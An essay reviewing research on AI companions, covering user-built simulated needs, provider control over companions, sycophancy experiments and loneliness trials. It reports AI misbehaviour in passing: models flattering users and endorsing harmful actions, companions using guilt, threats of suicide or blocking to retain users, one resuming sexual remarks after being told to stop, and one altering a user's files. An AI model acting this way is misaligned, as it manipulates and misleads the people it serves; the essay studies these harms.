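Some people deliberately give their companions simulated needs. Feng, Xiao and Shen read the code of twelve open-source projects, then interviewed ten women who had built or modified companions on general models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Nine of the women described their companion as a romantic partner, and six had no programming experience when they started.

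One participant first came to Claude to satisfy her own desires. After she began to see him as a partner, she built what she called a "desire system", a file where he could record wishes he might never be able to fulfil. Otherwise, she said, she could just have had him generate what she wanted. He rarely went back to the file, but she thought his wishes deserved to be kept somewhere.

Another participant connected her companion to email so he could write to pen pals without her. Forwarding the messages herself would have been much easier, but she wanted him to be able to keep some things private from her. She found the work exhausting and he used the email only a few times, but she didn't regret it.

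The same woman had once mentioned a school she regretted not attending. When a timer she had set up later activated the model, it looked up the school's website. She took this as an attempt to find out what had drawn her there, and was deeply moved. The interviewer asked whether the programming changed her feelings, and she said no. She had set the timer, but she believed the model had chosen for itself what to do next.

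Her answer supports part of Danaher's case. Dana's ability to inspect Tom's settings may not make him seem less like a partner, since these women had chosen their companions' settings themselves. Her answer doesn't show that the wishes are real. A model that starts with a record of past conversations, a web browser and no particular task has to do something, and whatever it does can look like a preference. Another participant said she knew AI had no consciousness, but that hers felt more like a being with a soul.

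The women also kept control. One let her companion act freely but required him to ask before spending money on a takeaway. The builder of the desire system left his diaries alone but told him to delete and revise a forum post that revealed her occupation. A third restricted her companion to reading files after he had altered some on her computer and broken their messaging connection. The woman with the email project was reluctant to install a camera, even one that kept its images on her own computer, partly because she wanted to look her best in front of her partner.

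Control could shift in the other direction too. One participant deleted much of her system prompt at her companion's "strong suggestion", after it complained that the prompt read like an instruction manual. Feng and colleagues see a risk if companies make such requests more persuasive, because a companion's stated wishes would then influence what it is allowed to do.

The mechanisms that the ten women reported gave their companions something like interests, but very little power to refuse and no power to leave. Nine of the women let their companions send the first message, and seven had companions that wrote records about themselves, such as diaries or lists of wishes. Only one had configured an option for the companion to decline a request or stay silent, and none of the nine kinds of mechanism that the researchers identified would let a companion end the relationship. The researchers did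 not check the systems themselves, and all ten participants came from one social media platform.

### The provider's power over the relationship

In February 2023, Luka released an update that removed sexually explicit role play from Replika. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) recounts that users returned to companions they had known for months or years and found them "cold", "distant" and "a different person". Research on Reddit posts found that users called the update a betrayal. The companions could now refuse something, as a friend should be able to. But Luka had made the decision, and users who asked their companion about it would not have reached anyone who could answer.

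Lange argues that philosophers have concentrated too much on what the AI lacks and too little on who controls it. He thinks the commitments of a personal relationship depend on three conditions:

- What each party contributes comes from that party, and not from an outsider's specifications.
- No outsider can decide at will how either party behaves.
- No outsider can replace either party while the relationship carries on.

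Ordinary friendships meet all three. So does the relationship between a child and a nanny, although the parents set her hours and can dismiss her. If the parents dislike her temperament, they have to hire someone else. Luka could change a companion's temperament while the user's conversation continued in the same app. Ayrin had a milder version of this problem each time a new Leo replaced the last.

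Lange compares the arrangement to the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides under a balcony and gives Christian the words to woo Roxane. Even if Roxane knew this, she couldn't hold Christian responsible for words that weren't his, and speaking to Christian wouldn't reach Cyrano. Telling users that a company runs their companion therefore doesn't solve the problem. Lange disagrees with Vallor's claim that nobody is on the other side of the mirror, arguing that somebody is there but in the wrong place.

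Lange objects to combining this power with a product that encourages users to expect commitment and a safe place to confide. He doesn't object to the power itself, since novelists have it over their characters. He imagines a financial firm that scripts its advisers' every move to win clients' personal trust, while keeping the right to replace an adviser or change the script. A disclaimer in the contract wouldn't cancel the reliance the firm had set out to create. He considers this a weighty reason against such designs, though other reasons can outweigh it.

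Under this arrangement, nobody in the conversation is bound by a companion's promise to be there. Someone outside the conversation decides how the companion will treat what a user confides in it, and if an update hurts her, nobody in the conversation can answer for the change. Lange says that even when a company reverses the update, it is making another product decision rather than apologising to her within the relationship.

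This argument has the advantage of not depending on whether the companion has feelings. A companion that performed care flawlessly, as Danaher imagines, would still be under the company's control. But users may have good reasons to want someone to have this power. OpenAI used it in April 2025 to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, and a company could use it to stop companions from making unwanted sexual advances. Lange's objection is then mostly about how the company uses the power and whether it must answer to users, for example by giving notice of changes.

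Users can also take some of the power for themselves. Lange accepts that his objection wouldn't apply to a companion if it ran on the user's own computer and she controlled its basic properties. Five of the ten women in Feng and colleagues' interviews kept the persona and its records separate from any single model so they could move the companion elsewhere. These measures may not preserve the companion's personality. Another participant had built her own system, but her companion no longer interpreted memories or expressed itself in the familiar way. She suspected the model had changed. She tried fixing the code and changing her expectations, then put the system aside for a while.

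If a user did gain complete control of her companion, she would replace the company in the role of Cyrano. The companion could then refuse her only as long as she allowed it to.

### Telling useful friction from retention

Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. To tell whether an objection or demand fits this description, one can ask what triggers it, who gains from it, and whether the user can end it without feeling guilty towards the companion.

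Suppose that Dana has made up with her sister and plans to spend the weekend with her. Tom might reply, "Didn't you say you had an exam on Monday?" or "So I'll be on my own for two days? I thought I mattered to you." Both replies question her plan. The exam prompts the first reply, which may help Dana, and she can settle the matter by saying that she has already revised. The second is prompted by her absence and may benefit the company if she stays or spends the weekend sending messages. She can end that discussion only by comforting Tom or ignoring his apparent hurt.

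The same questions apply to the cases above:

| Friction | What triggers it | Who gains | Can the user end it without guilt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking before ordering a takeaway | A purchase | The user | Yes, by answering |
| Asking for proof of love each morning | The user's greeting | Possibly the company | Not easily |
| Blocking the user after a quarrel | An argument | The company, if she pays for more messages | Only by giving him up or winning him back |
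| Threatening suicide | A breakup | Nobody, as it turned out | No |

The question about guilt concerns only guilt over the companion's feelings. If the frank Tom tells Dana that she has been unfair to Kate, Dana may feel guilty, and perhaps she should. But her guilt is about Kate, and closing the app doesn't wrong Tom. Similarly, a companion can keep refusing to help with something dangerous without making the user responsible for its happiness.

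Friction that benefits a company can also be good for the user, so the test is whether she would endorse it on reflection. Some people who enjoy drama would. Ayrin asked for a possessive boyfriend, and a little jealousy in a role play she requested is harmless enough if it ends when she says so. But when the woman with the companion from the book told it to stop making sexual remarks, it apologised and then started again.

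The trigger is often the hardest part to establish because a user sees only the message. A companion that writes "I've been thinking about you" may be responding to something the user said or to a timer that measures her silence. Someone who can read the code or compare many conversations has a better chance of finding out which.

The test also assumes that only people and companies can gain. If a companion had needs of its own, its objections might serve those needs, and some guilt towards it might be deserved. Nyholm noted years ago that some robotics experts already considered certain robots conscious, depending on the definition. It is still an open question whether any AI has real needs, and a companion's pleas are poor evidence because a persona can produce the same words whether or not it has them.

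## What constant agreement does to judgement and to other relationships

The devoted Tom's persona ends with the sentence "Tom makes Dana feel understood." Most people want this from a partner, and psychologists think it matters a great deal. They call it perceived partner responsiveness, which *Mind the Gap* describes as the feeling that a partner understands, validates and cares about the most important aspects of oneself. Harry Reis (2007) proposed it as a possible organising theme for the study of relationships. Anyone who thinks constant agreement is harmful therefore has to explain how it differs from making a partner feel understood, which does people so much good.

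### Feeling understood

*Responsiveness in romantic partners' interactions* (2023) describes how intimacy arises. One person discloses something, the other responds, and the first judges whether the response showed understanding, validation and care. *Intimacy as an interpersonal process* (1998) tested this account by having participants fill in a diary right after each social interaction for a week or two. How intimate an interaction felt was linked to what both people had disclosed and how responsive the other person had seemed. Tom can respond within seconds, but anything he discloses about himself is invented.

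Responsiveness between two people can build on itself. Jolink, Chang and Algoe (2021), in *Perceived Partner Responsiveness Forecasts Behavioral Intimacy as Measured by Affectionate Touch*, followed romantic couples and found more affectionate touch where people saw their partner as responsive. People who received that touch tended to see their partner as more responsive the next day.

Feeling understood may also help people handle conflict. *Spanish Adaptation of the Perceived Responsiveness and Insensitivity Scale* (2025) cites research linking responsiveness to forgiveness, gratitude and constructive ways to resolve arguments. In *The Interpersonal Side Of Intellectual Humility*, Reis suggests that people who feel close to those around them are more comfortable with intellectual humility, the recognition that one's views may be wrong. In *Conversations for Change* (2023), Thorson, Beck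 and colleagues had 937 people hold four weekly guided conversations with a new partner. Participants who felt friendlier towards their partner tended to gain more humility.

If the same applies to chatbots, Tom's validation could be good for Dana and Kate. Dana might feel secure enough to consider that she had overreacted.

### Disagreement and repair

Partners also have to tell each other things neither wants to hear. In research published in 2009, the psychologist Nickola Overall and colleagues filmed couples discussing what each wanted the other to change. Direct requests and criticism seemed less successful at the time than softer approaches, but they predicted more change over the following year. The softer approaches would have been rated higher right after the conversation, much as users are more likely to give a thumbs-up to a companion that avoids the subject.

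For *Intellectual humility in romantic relationships* (2025), Jongman-Sereno, Reich and colleagues surveyed both members of 74 heterosexual couples about their relationship and how they behaved in arguments. Couples fared better when the partners were more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The survey can't show which came first, since it is easier to concede a point in a happy relationship.

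A companion can disagree and still be responsive. The frank Tom's reply about Kate offered Dana both an objection and the understanding that Reis describes.

### Rogers and acceptance

Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who developed client-centred therapy, made the best-known case for acceptance without conditions. In the 1950s, he argued that clients change when their therapist shows them unconditional positive regard, which means caring about them whatever they feel or say. He reasoned that people who have had to earn approval learn to hide or deny the parts of themselves that might put it at risk. Once they no longer fear losing someone's regard, he thought, they can examine those parts honestly.

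Rogers thought a therapist could show positive regard without agreeing with the client. A therapist can accept Dana's fury at her sister without endorsing her plan to cut Kate off. Rogers also wanted therapists to be genuine, so one who privately thought the plan was a mistake shouldn't pretend to admire it. Studies have generally found that clients do somewhat better when the therapist shows more positive regard, though this may be partly because clients who are improving are easier to like.

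*Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency*, which compares seeking help from people and from AI, says chatbots offer a synthetic form of unconditional positive regard, free of judgement and fatigue. This may be enough for some people. The man who wanted his companion only to listen was asking for acceptance, which it could give without endorsing anything he had done. The experiments on sycophancy mostly tested agreement with people's views and actions rather than this kind of acceptance.

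### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of the Stanford research that used Reddit quarrels. The researchers first tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

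That figure measures what the researchers call social sycophancy, which is affirming the user rather than a factual claim. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", the reply flatters the user while contradicting them. Models rarely told users outright that they were right. In an example from Stanford, a user had pretended to their girlfriend to be unemployed for two years. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

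The test had three parts:

- On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models did so considerably more often.
- On 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author in 51% of cases. One author had left rubbish in a park that had no bins.
- On 6,560 statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal actions, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. One statement proposed forging a supervisor's signature.

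The Reddit community's own rate was 0% by design, so the 51% doesn't mean that models approve of half of all bad behaviour. On the other two sets, the researchers counted only replies that clearly affirmed or rejected the action. For the typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 advice requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. Models often sided with the user when they took a clear side, but most of their replies did not take one. Companies have since replaced some of the models tested, including GPT-4o.

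### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dilemma and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did.

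Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were after the sycophantic reply.

| Situation | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
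| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The live chat most resembles Dana's conversation with Tom. It had the smallest effects, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, but a full point of extra conviction after one short chat is still substantial. The researchers also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after the non-sycophantic replies, compared with 50% after the sycophantic ones. Letters written for researchers are closer to real-life apologies than ratings are, though they aren't equivalent.

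Participants rated the sycophantic replies that had this effect about 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. They often called sycophantic chatbots "objective" or "fair".

The two experiments with imagined dilemmas also tested possible remedies. A warm, human-like tone did not significantly change the effect on conviction or repair, which suggests that a cooler style wouldn't protect people if the content stayed the same. Labelling replies as AI-written didn't protect people either. Participants trusted a reply less and rated its quality lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their view of the quarrel about as much as when they thought a person had written it.

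It is less clear how much of these differences sycophancy itself caused, because the comparison chatbot was disapproving. Suppose Dana would rate herself 5 out of 7 for being right if she talked to nobody. If a sycophantic chatbot left her at 5 and a critical one lowered her to 4, the experiment would record the same gap as if flattery had raised her from 4 to 5. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. A companion that merely doesn't object may therefore seem to its user to agree.

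Greater conviction isn't always a mistake, either. Reddit readers had judged the person in each imagined dilemma to be in the wrong, but nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have been right. If Kate really had belittled Dana for twenty years, a chatbot might have helped Dana by making her less inclined to apologise.

### Perry's case for friction

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote *Science*'s commentary on these experiments, *In defense of social friction* (2026). In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, she said that friction with other people feels bad, "but we learn from it". People find out how their behaviour affects others and how to fit into their social world. If an agreeable chatbot keeps giving them distorted feedback instead, they will gradually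 know less about how to get along with each other.

The experiments fit the first half of this argument. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or address that person's point of view, which a frank friend might have raised. Participants who read these replies were also less willing to make amends.

But the experiments don't show that the friction has to come from a human. A language model also wrote the non-sycophantic replies, and participants who read them were more willing to apologise. Flattery that supposedly came from a person had much the same effect as flattery from an AI. A friend who always takes Dana's side could mislead her just as badly. Perry's argument is therefore a better objection to the devoted Tom than to the frank one.

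The second half, about losing social skill, predicts changes that build up over time, but none of these experiments lasted longer than one sitting. *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency* suggests a possible mechanism, drawn from cognitive behavioural therapy. People who avoid what they fear never learn that they could have coped with it, so the fear remains. Someone who takes every quarrel to a chatbot because criticism is frightening may never discover that criticism is bearable. This is plausible, but it is an inference from research on anxiety.

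*Against frictionless AI* (Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, 2026) makes a wider argument that also covers writing and study. It argues that moderate difficulty helps people learn and find meaning, while too much overwhelms them, and extends this to friendship and love. The evidence comes mainly from research on effort and meaning, so it doesn't show how much disagreement a good friendship needs.

Zohar and colleagues accept exceptions. They think it would be cruel to deny an AI companion to an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends. They also think corrective feedback matters less to her than to an adolescent still learning to form relationships.

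### What people expect after talking to an agreeable chatbot

Lujain Ibrahim, who led the experiments on warmth training, also worked with Cheng, Lee and others on *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The first four of its five studies concern other relationships. They mostly compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which avoids the main weakness of Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

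The results use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the usual spread of scores. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The 228 people in the first study valued emotional support (*d* = 0.77) and esteem support (*d* = 0.64), such as recognition of their strengths, more from someone close to them than from an AI. The difference for practical information was not significant.

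In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with one of the chatbots. Those who had the sycophantic one felt they had received more of the support people had said they wanted from each other, both emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and esteem support (*d* = 0.73), but no more useful information.

In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally consult, such as a friend, partner or relative. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (*d* = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the matter enough (*d* = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

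If Dana has spent an hour telling Tom about the birthday, she might decide not to ring a friend who knows Kate, and so miss the conversation in which the baby was most likely to come up. The study measured only what people expected, not whether they made the call or how it went.

### Three weeks of agreement

The fourth study is the most relevant to companions because it lasted longest. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those given a chatbot were asked to have twelve conversations of 7 to 20 turns over three weeks, and about 84% completed all twelve. Participants chose from 16 topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

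People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. They found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and intended more strongly to act on the advice. An analysis found that this advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice.

Both groups still preferred consulting friends and family to consulting the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (*d* = 0.19). The difference seems to have arisen because people felt understood, found the conversations helpful and felt good afterwards, rather than because the chatbot made them more certain.

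Satisfaction with real social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group (*d* = 0.20). If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the neutral group about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The difference is small for any one person, and most people in both groups were fairly satisfied.

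The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and felt about equally understood by them, so the agreeable chatbot did not isolate people on average. People in the neutral group felt more understood by humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points. The smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. Friends seem to have been as understanding as before, but less satisfying compared with a chatbot that appeared to understand everything immediately.

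That explanation is attractive but unproven. The researchers assigned people to chatbots but didn't control the size of the gap, so something else that affected both the gap and satisfaction could have produced the same pattern. They tested one rival explanation, that people think worse of whoever they quarrelled with after sycophantic conversations. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not increase blame towards the other person or reduce perspective-taking, compared with a neutral one.

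This also suggests that part of the large effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving chatbot. They asked different questions, about how right participants thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, so both findings can be true.

The three-week study also gave validation a fair chance to show benefits. Research on responsiveness suggests that people who feel understood become humbler about their opinions and feel more connected to others. But intellectual humility was almost identical in the sycophantic and neutral groups (*d* = 0.01), and participants did not come to feel significantly more understood by people. Perhaps validation only has these effects when it comes from someone who could have failed to understand, or perhaps three weeks with a chatbot is too short.

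The same humility figure also counts against the more alarming predictions, because humility should have fallen if constant agreement quickly made people arrogant. Nor did participants rate themselves more favourably against the average person. They showed a slight tendency to rate themselves above people they knew, but this could easily be chance.

Other limits make the satisfaction result less certain. The researchers preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. They reported the difference from the neutral chatbot group, not from the group with no chatbot, so neutral conversations may have raised satisfaction a little while agreement had no effect. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

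### From a prompted chatbot to a chosen companion

Nobody in these experiments had configured a companion. The sycophantic chatbot in the three-week study was GPT-4o with instructions to agree, and it had no memory between sessions. Participants were paid to discuss dilemmas with it and knew the study would end.

Some of the findings probably carry over to AI companions. Companion users know they are talking to an AI, but knowing this did not protect participants from flattery. The effect also does not seem limited to lonely or unusually trusting people, since in the three-week study it was not concentrated among those with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice.

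The size of the effect is harder to predict. A companion's user may talk to it every day for years, and it can remember each of her complaints. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone interacts with a model. But the researchers chose topics on which agreement could do a lot of harm, while much of what people say to companions is about homework or dinner, where it does little. Chu and colleagues also found that Replika companions mostly responded to distress with questions.

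Dana may also discount what Tom says because he is supposed to be on her side. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective. A boyfriend who adores her doesn't seem objective, so his support might sway her less than the same words from plain ChatGPT. But people also listen to those they love, and no experiment has yet tested which influence is stronger with an established companion.

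Another difference is what the companion is compared with. The drop in satisfaction seems to depend on people comparing a chatbot with friends and family. Vera's alternative to Teddy was talking to herself or the dogs, so there may be few relationships for the comparison to harm. The finding is more worrying for someone with a patient husband and an even more patient companion.

### Expectations of partners

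Many users of romantic companions have a human partner. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* cites a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 in which about one in seven of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. The sixteen young adults interviewed for the paper describe several ways such chatbots could affect what people expect of each other.

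Some had raised their standards in ways that sound healthy. One woman's former boyfriend had never listened to her, and her chatbot made her realise that she wanted someone who did. She also learned to say when she was upset instead of bottling it up and exploding later. A man whose previous girlfriend hadn't liked him talking to anyone was confused at first when his companion encouraged him to have a life of his own. He thought the experience had made him a better boyfriend. The woman whose companion was based on a possessive character from a book said she now knew what to avoid.

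Others had raised their standards too high or stopped looking. The same woman's companion had been a multimillionaire with a sports car, and for a time he made her think such men might be easy to find. A man who used Grok called it "the perfect model" and said it made people's faults easier to notice. One woman was less interested in talking to her boyfriend and called him "probably the biggest victim of that", though she didn't think it was a big problem. Another said she could now accept a loveless marriage arranged by her family, as long as it didn't hurt her, because she had already had an ideal relationship with her companion.

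Talking to a companion can apparently both help and harm the same person. A Character.AI user who grew up in an angry family said her companion's questions about her feelings had made her calmer and more patient with other people. She also said that after so much one-sided validation, she had lost some of her ability to comfort others. The companion gave her practice at naming her own emotions but little at responding to anyone else's, which would explain both changes.

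One participant thought that having both AI and human partners gave her a clearer sense of what people can realistically do. This fits the idea that expectations come from comparison, but these are all participants' own accounts of why they changed. Someone who has just left a neglectful boyfriend might raise her standards without using a chatbot. The participants had also volunteered to talk about their relationships, and the researchers warn against attributing the changes to the AI.

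Critics also worry that compliant AI girlfriends will teach men to expect compliant women. One man in the study, who had created a companion who accepted him unconditionally, said he now wanted a partner to be "a little more obedient", though he knew this wasn't realistic. His remark gives the worry some support, but it can't show how common such a change is or whether the companion caused it. The study didn't measure participants' attitudes to women before and after they used a companion.

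Women configure ideal partners too. *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark* analyses online posts by Chinese women about their AI companions and finds two main types of man: the gentle, affectionate "milky puppy", whom women admired in over a third of the posts, and the dominant CEO familiar from television dramas. The study concludes that users both repeat conventional ideas of romance and experiment with them. Because it describes only what women asked for, it can't show whether long-term use of a companion changes how they treat human partners.

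According to *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, research on romantic chatbots still relies on observation rather than randomised trials. People who already want an obedient partner may be more likely to build one, so even if surveys found that users held more sexist views, that wouldn't show that the companions were responsible. A better test would randomly assign people to companions that differ in how readily they comply, then measure how the users treat their dates and partners months later.

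## Loneliness, wellbeing and dependence over weeks and months

Loneliness is easier to test than expectations of partners, and several research teams have run randomised trials on it. Participants talked to a chatbot for between fifteen minutes and four weeks, and other researchers surveyed users for about a year. The evidence that companions relieve loneliness is weaker over longer periods. Most of the trials compare a companion with something quite different, such as a video, a diary or another person, so they can't show whether a companion that disagreed more would do better or worse.

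### Relief after fifteen minutes

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had online participants spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some chatted with an AI named Jessie, some chatted with the same AI believing it was a person, and some chatted with another participant. The others watched YouTube or did nothing. Everyone rated how lonely they felt at that moment on a 100-point scale, both before and after the 15 minutes.

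| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they took for a person | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to Jessie, the AI, eased loneliness about as much as talking to another participant did. Loneliness fell slightly after people watched YouTube, though that could be chance, and rose among those who sat alone with their thoughts. But the groups were small, with 54 people talking to the AI and 46 to another participant. The human partners were strangers doing a paid task, so the result doesn't mean that a chatbot is as good as a friend. Jessie ran on a version of GPT-3, and a current model might do better.

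In a larger experiment, 1,381 people each talked to one of three chatbots that ran on GPT-4: a caring one named Jessie, a general assistant instructed to be formal and avoid personal interaction, and a limited chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and barely changed with the limited chatbot. People gave Jessie 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, compared with 25 for the assistant. Feeling heard statistically explained more of Jessie's advantage than how competent the chatbot seemed.

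This experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of a caring manner, but the researchers didn't vary how readily Jessie agreed, so the result gives no reason to think that relief depends on flattery.

De Freitas and colleagues also had 314 people talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they were. Loneliness fell by about 6 points during the average session. Over the week, it gradually fell at about the same rate in both groups. Jessie seems to have given people some relief each day without that relief building up.

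### Two weeks with a chatbot or a stranger

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, another chatted with an AI friend called Sam, and a third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, with instructions to listen, validate feelings and show care.

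Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other and by about 2% among those who talked to Sam, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Writing in a journal worked as well as talking to Sam. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students felt less bad after a chat with Sam than after writing in the journal, but this didn't make them less lonely at the end. These findings are compatible with the results for Jessie, since De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness right after a conversation.

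*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed far less towards Sam than towards each other. Li thinks this may explain the result. With a chatbot, she said, "you never have the chance to give something back", whereas supporting another person makes people feel that they matter. If she is right, a companion's lack of needs may affect loneliness more than its agreeableness does.

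The experiment didn't test that explanation, and the fellow students had other advantages. They could suggest lunch or a study group, and a third of the students in that group exchanged contact details with their partners. The pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before texting. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Researchers could test Li's idea more directly by giving some students a Sam that sometimes asked for support. They would also need lonelier participants, because most of these students were not very lonely at the start.

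Other trials of a few weeks have found little effect in either direction. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days, and found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their interactions with family and friends. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial of warmer models also found no measurable benefit for mental health.

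*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports the trial that best isolates agreement over several weeks. People with the agreeable chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions. Even this trial doesn't settle whether agreement makes people lonelier, because someone can be less satisfied with their friends without being lonely.

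### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also take chatbots away from people who already use them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Half gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the other half for one day, using software that blocked more than thirty of them.

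Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference was 0.16. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood and general psychological wellbeing did not change significantly.

These differences are small. Participants also knew what they had given up, so some may have made a special effort to see people, or expected to feel less lonely and answered accordingly. About 30% of participants did not complete the later survey. Still, because the experiment randomised existing users, it is better evidence of cause than most research on long-term use.

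Very little of that use was for companionship. Most participants said they used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. During the ban, some people asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. A chatbot may therefore make people slightly lonelier by answering questions that would otherwise have started a conversation with another person.

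That explanation doesn't depend on flattery. Even if Tom argued with Dana about Kate every evening, their conversations would still take up the evening. A developer could therefore remove a companion's sycophancy without affecting this problem.

### Companionship and wellbeing on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 12% chose companionship as their one main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" when describing their chatbot in their own words. The researchers measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

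People who used chatbots more intensely reported higher wellbeing, but at any given intensity, those who used them for companionship reported lower wellbeing than those who used them for other things. This was true whether the researchers identified companionship use from the main reason people gave, from their descriptions or from the chats that 237 of them donated.

Among people whose main reason for using chatbots was companionship, the association with lower wellbeing was stronger for those who used them more intensely or confided in them more. The result for confiding is surprising, because confiding in other people usually goes with higher wellbeing. But neither pattern was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship use from people's own descriptions, so both are less certain than the main result.

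The survey can't show that companionship lowers wellbeing. Talking to a companion might make people unhappier, perhaps by taking time away from friends. But unhappy people might also be more likely to look for a companion. Or something else, such as losing a job, might lead to both. A survey taken at one point in time could give the same results in all three cases.

The donated chats make it hard to rule out that unhappiness came before chatbot use. Of the conversations in which people revealed the most about themselves, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. One user recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could become a "pretend parent". That person's unhappiness began long before Character.AI existed, or at least for reasons unrelated to it.

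In the study summarized in Stanford's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, people with few friends were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. This use was associated with lower wellbeing to about the same degree whether people had many close friends and relatives or few. The chatbots did not appear to make up for missing friends or to do lonelier people extra harm, although the summary suggests that people with few friends are at particular risk.

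### Following users for a year

Researchers who survey the same people repeatedly can at least see which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. Only 979 answered all four surveys, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026). In each survey, 26–30% had recently used chatbots socially, which could mean asking for advice on a life decision as well as seeking company.

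People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and similar in size. However, the study measured isolation with a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but heavier use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

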